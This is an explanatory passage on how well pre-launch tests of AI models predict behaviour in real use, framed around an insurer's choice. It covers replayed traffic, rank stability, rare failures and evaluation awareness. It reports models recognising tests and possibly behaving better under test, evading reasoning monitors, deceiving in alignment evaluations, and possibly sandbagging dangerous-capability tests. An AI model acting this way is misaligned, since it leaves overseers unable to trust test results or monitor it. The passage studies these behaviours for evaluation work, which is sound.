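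Before launch, the insurer has no conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

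A replay can't show how the member would respond to the new model, because her messages come from a conversation with the old one. If the new model asks which treatment she means, the replay ends before she can answer. Better software won't fix this. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they measured kinds of misbehaviour. In the Oxford trial, which measured people's decisions, the exchange between user and model was a large part of the problem.

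### When a ranking carries over and a score does not

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, argues that the ranking of models can carry over to new conditions even when their absolute scores don't. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as the author of a new book on benchmarks who has studied where they went wrong and why they have driven progress anyway. The ranking argument offers one explanation, since a developer who repeatedly picks the better of two methods will make progress even if both scores are far too high.

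Rankings are more stable than scores because a change in conditions often affects all models in the same direction. If real requests are vaguer than test questions and every model loses about 20 points, the test scores are all about 20 points too high, but the order is the same. Correcting FrontierMath, for example, raised every model's score but left the order much the same.

The figures that Williams and colleagues published allow a test of the argument on behaviour in use. The table gives the share of challenging prompts on which each model misbehaved, and the cases per 100,000 replies in use:

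| Model | Non-violent wrongdoing, test | Non-violent wrongdoing, use | Hate, test | Hate, use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.4% | 31.0 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.3% | 23.6 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% | 13.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 11.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 |

For non-violent wrongdoing, the test put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.8, but gave a very poor estimate of the rate. When the researchers used the three earlier models to convert GPT-5.4's test result into a rate, they got 0.7 per 100,000, about a sixteenth of the true figure. Hardt describes this pattern.

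The hate category shows the opposite. The rank correlation is zero, mainly because GPT-5 did badly in the test but had the lowest rate in use. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 are almost tied in use, and swapping them would raise the correlation to 0.4. Yet the converted rate for GPT-5.4 was 18.6, about half the true rate of 39.0. With four models and two categories, these correlations are very uncertain, but they are enough to show that a test ranking doesn't always hold in use.

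A ranking is least likely to hold when a change in conditions affects models differently. On ShellBench, changing the harness alone reordered the top three. Developers can also make a ranking unreliable by training heavily on material that resembles a public test, which raises their model's score more than its usefulness.

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for the insurer. If the five candidates would resolve 40%, 45%, 50%, 52% and 55% of requests, the insurer could use a correct ranking to choose the best one, but members would still have to phone for 45% of their requests.

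### Failures too rare for the test

A test may also predict the overall level well and miss a rare failure completely. Suppose the assistant reveals another member's medical history in one request out of 100,000. The chance that a test of 10,000 random requests contains no such failure is:

0.99999^10,000 = 0.905, or about 90%

The test would probably miss the failure, which would occur about ten times a day at one million requests a day. By the zero-failure formula, the insurer would need to test about 300,000 random requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

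Replaying traffic makes tests of that size possible, but it doesn't remove the limit. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour must be for them to be confident of finding it. They assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. Because counts vary by chance, a behaviour must be common enough to appear about 20 times on average to be almost certain of appearing at least ten times, which gives a threshold of about one in 35,000 conversations. At the insurer's volume, a failure just below that rate could happen 28 times a day.

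Random sampling takes more tests than necessary if the insurer has some idea of where a failure will occur. Suppose that leaks happen only when two members share a surname, and that such requests make up 1% of traffic. If the overall leak rate is one in 100,000, then one in 1,000 of these requests leaks. A test of 10,000 of them would find about ten leaks, and almost certainly at least one. Multiplying the measured rate by 1% gives the rate for all traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of stratified sampling for future work.

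A test for leaks only works if the insurer includes the kind of request that causes them. If the leaks have another cause, 10,000 requests about shared surnames could all pass. Replaying old conversations has the same problem when the assistant gains new features, because those conversations can't contain requests that members could not yet make. For severe failures, limiting the assistant's permissions is therefore safer than relying on a test.

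### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves the same way in a test and in use. A model that recognises it is being tested could behave better in the test than it does in use. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

First, they showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Second, a monitor searched the tested model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. Third, another monitor looked for metagaming, which OpenAI describes as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario. A model that reasons about how a grader will mark its answer is metagaming, even if it never mentions a test.

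| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

Another advantage of replaying traffic is that all three rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones.

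The first measure shows what a model can recognise when asked, but not what it notices while working. The copy's reasoning suggests it relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations it got wrong, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The second measure can miss a model that recognises a test without writing that down. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they recognise a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Written reasoning may also be getting less informative, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

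According to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. The statement about evaluation awareness gives no rate, so a buyer can't use it to adjust a score.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. Researchers have tried to check this by suppressing the recognition and observing whether the model's behaviour changes. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how Anthropic found patterns inside the model that represent ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", and weakened them while the model worked. The model then said less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

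Even with these patterns weakened, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for only part of the model's improvement. It suspects a fairly innocent mechanism, in which noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. In a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing one representation of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour, according to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov’s Shortform*. Weakening a pattern inside a network may have side effects, so the loss of awareness may not explain all of the extra misbehaviour.

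In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Across all the tests, it deceived less often in those samples, but this was because of differences between the test environments. Within individual environments, there was no consistent link between awareness and deception.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Both environments have 100 samples:

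| | Aware samples that deceive | Unaware samples that deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 2 of 40 (5%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Environment B | 3 of 10 (30%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| Total | 5 of 50 (10%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |

Within each environment, the model deceives equally often whether or not it is aware of being tested. Its overall rate of deception is still half as high when it is aware, because it recognises environment A as a test more often and A prompts less deception. Apollo Research therefore no longer treats the overall correlation as clear evidence that awareness made GPT-5 more honest, but it still couldn't rule out that the model behaves better in Apollo's tests than in use.

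Transformer quotes Apollo Research's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, given its higher rates of awareness that it was being tested. A buyer should therefore give the low rates little weight, though they aren't evidence that Astra behaves badly when it thinks nobody is testing it.

### Which scores are most at risk

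Of the four scores, the refusal rate is probably the most likely to be distorted by a model behaving differently in tests than in use. A model only has to be cautious to refuse, and it can be more cautious in a test than elsewhere. A list of bluntly harmful requests is also easy to recognise as a test.

Jailbreak resistance also depends on caution, but real jailbreaks are strange and artificial in much the same way as test ones. If a model refuses an odd prompt because it looks like a test, it will probably refuse the same prompt from a real attacker. Recognising a test has less effect on accuracy and robustness because it doesn't supply knowledge that the model lacks. A model could still do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra sandbagged some biological-risk tests, but a real lack of progress would produce the same results. Sandbagging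 is a bigger concern for tests of dangerous abilities than for questions about insurance.

This order of risk is an inference, because none of the experiments on Claude and GPT-5 compared refusal rates with and without awareness of being tested. They measured deception and other misaligned behaviour.

The insurer could make that comparison roughly by sending the model 200 harmful requests twice, once as bare prompts and once as the next message in a copy of a real member's conversation. Suppose the model refuses 98% of the bare prompts and 91% of the embedded ones. The seven-point difference wouldn't prove that the model had recognised the test, because the extra context might have distracted it. But members make their requests in the middle of conversations, so the insurer should base its plans on the 91% figure.
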